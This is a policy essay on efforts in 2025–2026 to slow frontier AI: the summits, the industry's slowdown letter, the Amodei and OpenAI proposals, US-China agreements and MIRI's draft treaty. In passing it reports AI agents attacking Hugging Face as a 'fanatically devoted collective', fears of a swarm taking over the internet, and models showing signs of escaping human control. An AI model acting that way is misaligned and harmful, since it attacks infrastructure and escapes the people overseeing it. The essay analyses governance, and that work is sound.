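The AI Futures Project's Plan A works only if the American and Chinese governments act together, and Yudkowsky argues in item 4 that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023 but did not put that decision on the agenda at any of them. Support for a joint slowdown came instead from inside the industry in the summer of 2026. By December, the heads of the leading American companies backed some form of joint slowdown, but no state had accepted a binding limit on AI capabilities.

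### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | Catastrophic risk in the text | Main promises | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Study the risks together and meet again | Nothing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Severe risks, including weapons and AI that evades human oversight | Work out shared thresholds for severe risk | Nothing |
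| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | None | Wider access to AI, and joint study of its effects on work and energy | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None | Voluntary sharing of tools, uses and good practice | Nothing |

American and Chinese officials signed the same warning at Bletchley, which was the summit's main achievement. Ministers at Seoul were more specific about the dangers and planned to prepare proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. Companies at Seoul separately promised to set thresholds. Several companies did publish thresholds, but the governments had none to announce in Paris.

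The Paris summit moved away from safety for political and commercial reasons that had little to do with new evidence about risk. President Macron wanted to promote Mistral, a French developer, and he used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. His officials widened the agenda to jobs, energy and access for poorer countries, which also gave more governments a reason to come. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

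The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. A year later in New Delhi, both countries signed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI, probably because it required so little of them.

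The most durable product of the series is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, leads about a hundred experts who review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. The United States backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, published in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, but the first edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof. The report gives diplomats who disagree about policy a common account of the facts, which is useful if they ever negotiate.

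Switzerland is to host the next summit in the series, in Geneva in 2027. Britain has a separate plan for its G20 presidency that year. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, so the Compact could reach both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text. Even if every member signs, the Compact as Burnham describes it would set out principles without limiting training.

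### A letter and two essays

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier models. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

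The letter was more cautious than some of the headlines about it. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sam Altman sounded more worried in person. He said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

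Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January he had still considered one fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

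He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

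Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not itself slow development but would let outsiders check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised similar access. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too.

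On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on the idea. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine the model. Regulators could then block its release or even its training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The law would cover the period before a model reaches the market, when the EU's powers are in doubt. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one. Amodei still rejects a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

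OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as their safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model does. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, would be one of the tests used to compare models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

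Some members of Congress want to go further than the companies do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence. The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is closer to Amodei's outline.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing yet; its signatories want tools for slowing automated AI development later | Governments, through an international effort |
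| Frontier Act, July | A company's AI development, if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary |
| Amodei, September | The pace at which models improve, by an amount he leaves open | Companies and evaluators first, then governments |
| Sanders and Casar, September | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI until federal rules exist | The federal government |
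| Amodei, 30 November | Training, internal use and release of models with unacceptable risks, and the use of new models to build stronger ones for 60 to 90 days | Regulators |
| OpenAI, 30 November | How far AI may exceed human abilities, in steps that depend on safeguards | Developers, under common standards |

Researchers who think the danger is near consider even the strictest company proposals too weak. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

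### Whether any developer has slowed

Two AI companies have paused some of their work for weeks at a time. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, after shorter interruptions in the summer. It now cites the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the delay of at least six weeks was to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has begun to wait 14 days before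 using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the new training run start. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on time in November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made the news. But the same article also provides the best evidence that the delay is real, which is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company would have spent those weeks refining finished models anyway. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to answer that.

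Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he hoped that slowing down would give alignment research an extra year or two. Gaining even one year would take nearly nine six-week delays, and the whole industry would have to join in. No comparable delay at Google DeepMind or xAI has become public, although Hassabis and Musk backed the September call.

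The delay still bears on items 4 and 5. Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Even with competition, a leading company can evidently hold back for a matter of weeks.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September with "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, so they should "stop pretending" that they needed permission, an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he wrote, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves.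 He made the same charge against the November outline.

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from pausing, as Anthropic soon showed. But his advice doesn't solve the collective action problem. If the two leading companies hold back for long, Google, xAI or a Chinese developer can overtake them, and Sacks himself thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If the two companies agree on a pace, they may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants government support for such an agreement.

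A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in the autumn, gives some support to the charge of capture. The bill would have overridden certain state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it included none of the sensible proposals in Amodei's essay. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out ideas, such as pacing, that were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

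The draft is a problem for Amodei, but it doesn't fit Sacks's theory well either. Sacks suspects the companies want heavy rules that would hold back their competitors, whereas critics complained that the draft's rules were too light on Anthropic. The November outline would bind the leading companies first, including their internal training. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice, and the next serious bill in Congress will show whether he is right.

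### Washington and Beijing

Trump dismissed the September appeals within two days and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord that sets no limit on what the companies may build, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. At the signing he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

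At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, Trump nevertheless set up a dialogue with President Xi Jinping on the risks and benefits of AI, and the two agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) agree on both points. Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, whereas Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump did not mean that development should stop; after the summit he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and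 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's agreement with President Biden two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern military uses of AI and do not limit how capable companies may make it.

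Official Chinese warnings about AI have become much stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

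The essay in the party journal is at least modest evidence that the Chinese government would consider a proposal for joint limits. It doesn't commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in the leader slowing down. Trump attributed this motive to the Chinese when he said they "want to stop our progress". But a country that only wanted to catch up would have little reason to tell its own officials that AI might kill everyone, since this makes it harder to justify racing later.

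The terms of a joint slowdown would be difficult to agree on. Amodei wants coordination with China and also tighter restrictions on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That may be good bargaining, but the Chinese government could see it as asking China to stay behind permanently.

### MIRI's draft agreement

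Yudkowsky's view of government action has developed since the list. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

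Two months later MIRI researchers published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with three main rules:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs above a certain size may go ahead with approved methods and under inspection.
- **Chips.** Members move their AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. An unmonitored site may have at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, worth about $500,000 in 2025.
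- **Research.** Members restrict work that would make general AI more capable, but exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

The draft agreement's ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a hundredth of California's threshold, and only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The agreement would ban training above its ceiling, whereas the EU and Californian laws give developers above their thresholds extra duties.

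MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because there are few things to watch. A handful of companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the restricted research, so governments could monitor them through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower protections. The draft also proceeds in stages, so states need not accept all of it at once.

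This may look like a reversal of item 4, but the draft is an attempt to meet that item's own condition, a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. A small example shows why hardware limits are not enough. Suppose somebody hides 16 H100s, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they would need about four years to reach the agreement's ceiling, and almost 2,000 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the largest known in 2025. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after a little over six years the same result would take a thousandth of the computing, and the hidden chips could produce it in two years. (Sixteen chips would also lack the memory for such a model, which helps, but better algorithms could ease that problem too.)

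The draft contradicts the tone of item 4 more than its logic. In 2022 Yudkowsky treated a worldwide halt as a condition nobody would meet. He now asks governments to meet it, which makes sense only if he thinks they might.

### Cheating, power and lost research

The ban on research is the least developed part of the draft and the hardest to verify. Ideas for better algorithms are harder for inspectors to track than chips, since they can be written down in a notebook. MIRI proposes a committee to decide which research counts as dangerous and a list of permitted methods, so that an unfamiliar method in a training run would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. MIRI's researchers have admitted that they do not yet have good answers about the details. This is a serious gap because the halt on software depends on the research ban.

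A second worry is that members would cheat or leave. In war games run by some supporters of Plan A, which would let development continue slowly under controls, such agreements often broke down. Over thirty years, governments change and the temptation to restart development grows. Members could make leaving harder, for example by agreeing on clear sanctions in advance. Defenders also argue that each state would protect itself by complying, since a superintelligence that nobody controls would kill the cheater's citizens too. That reason would only sway leaders who believe it, and Trump says he doesn't.

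Any body that decides who may train AI would also hold great power. MIRI's earlier version had a strong central authority. The November draft instead leaves most of the verification to the leading states' own intelligence services, with an international body coordinating them. That reduces the danger of an unaccountable world agency, but smaller countries would have to trust the United States and China to police each other and themselves. Continuing the race also concentrates power in the companies that win it and the governments that control them.

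The objection with the most support among safety researchers is that a halt would deprive them of their best research material. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from, while today's are "an almost endless gold mine". Supporters of Plan A likewise hope that controlled AI systems, somewhat stronger than today's, can do much of the alignment research. Those who favour a halt reply that an AI capable of the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust, and that the international body could permit particular experiments. Both sides agree that time is valuable, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the length of each stage matters even if AI systems do most of the work.

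The two plans are also more alike than their supporters sometimes suggest. Both need monitored data centres, a way to detect cheating and an agreement between the United States and China. Governments could put all three in place before deciding whether to slow down or stop.

### From statements to limits

Respectable opinion has changed a lot since Yudkowsky's list appeared. Six months after the list, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described people who thought they might build a machine able to remake the world, but dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating too many people. In 2026 the chief executives of the leading companies asked for a slowdown, a British prime minister warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and a Chinese party journal discussed human survival. Yudkowsky did not predict this in item 4, and some employees of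 Facebook AI Research's successor at Meta even signed the July letter.

These statements are less independent than they look. Altman and Musk backed Amodei within hours, all three November appeals came on the same day, and almost everyone was reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that asks for a rule binding everybody also gives up nothing until the rule exists. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, because each company lost weeks it could have used to get ahead.

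Governments have done less. On 22 September, a group of world leaders proposed establishing control over AI, but the United States and China did not join, according to a headline in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). So far, the new channel obliges the two countries to tell each other about a disaster, but not to prevent one. It would help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and it might develop into something that could support verification, as Cold War hotlines preceded arms control.

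The dates are the most discouraging part. Burnham hopes to have the G20 agree on principles in November 2027, but Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covers March to September of that year.
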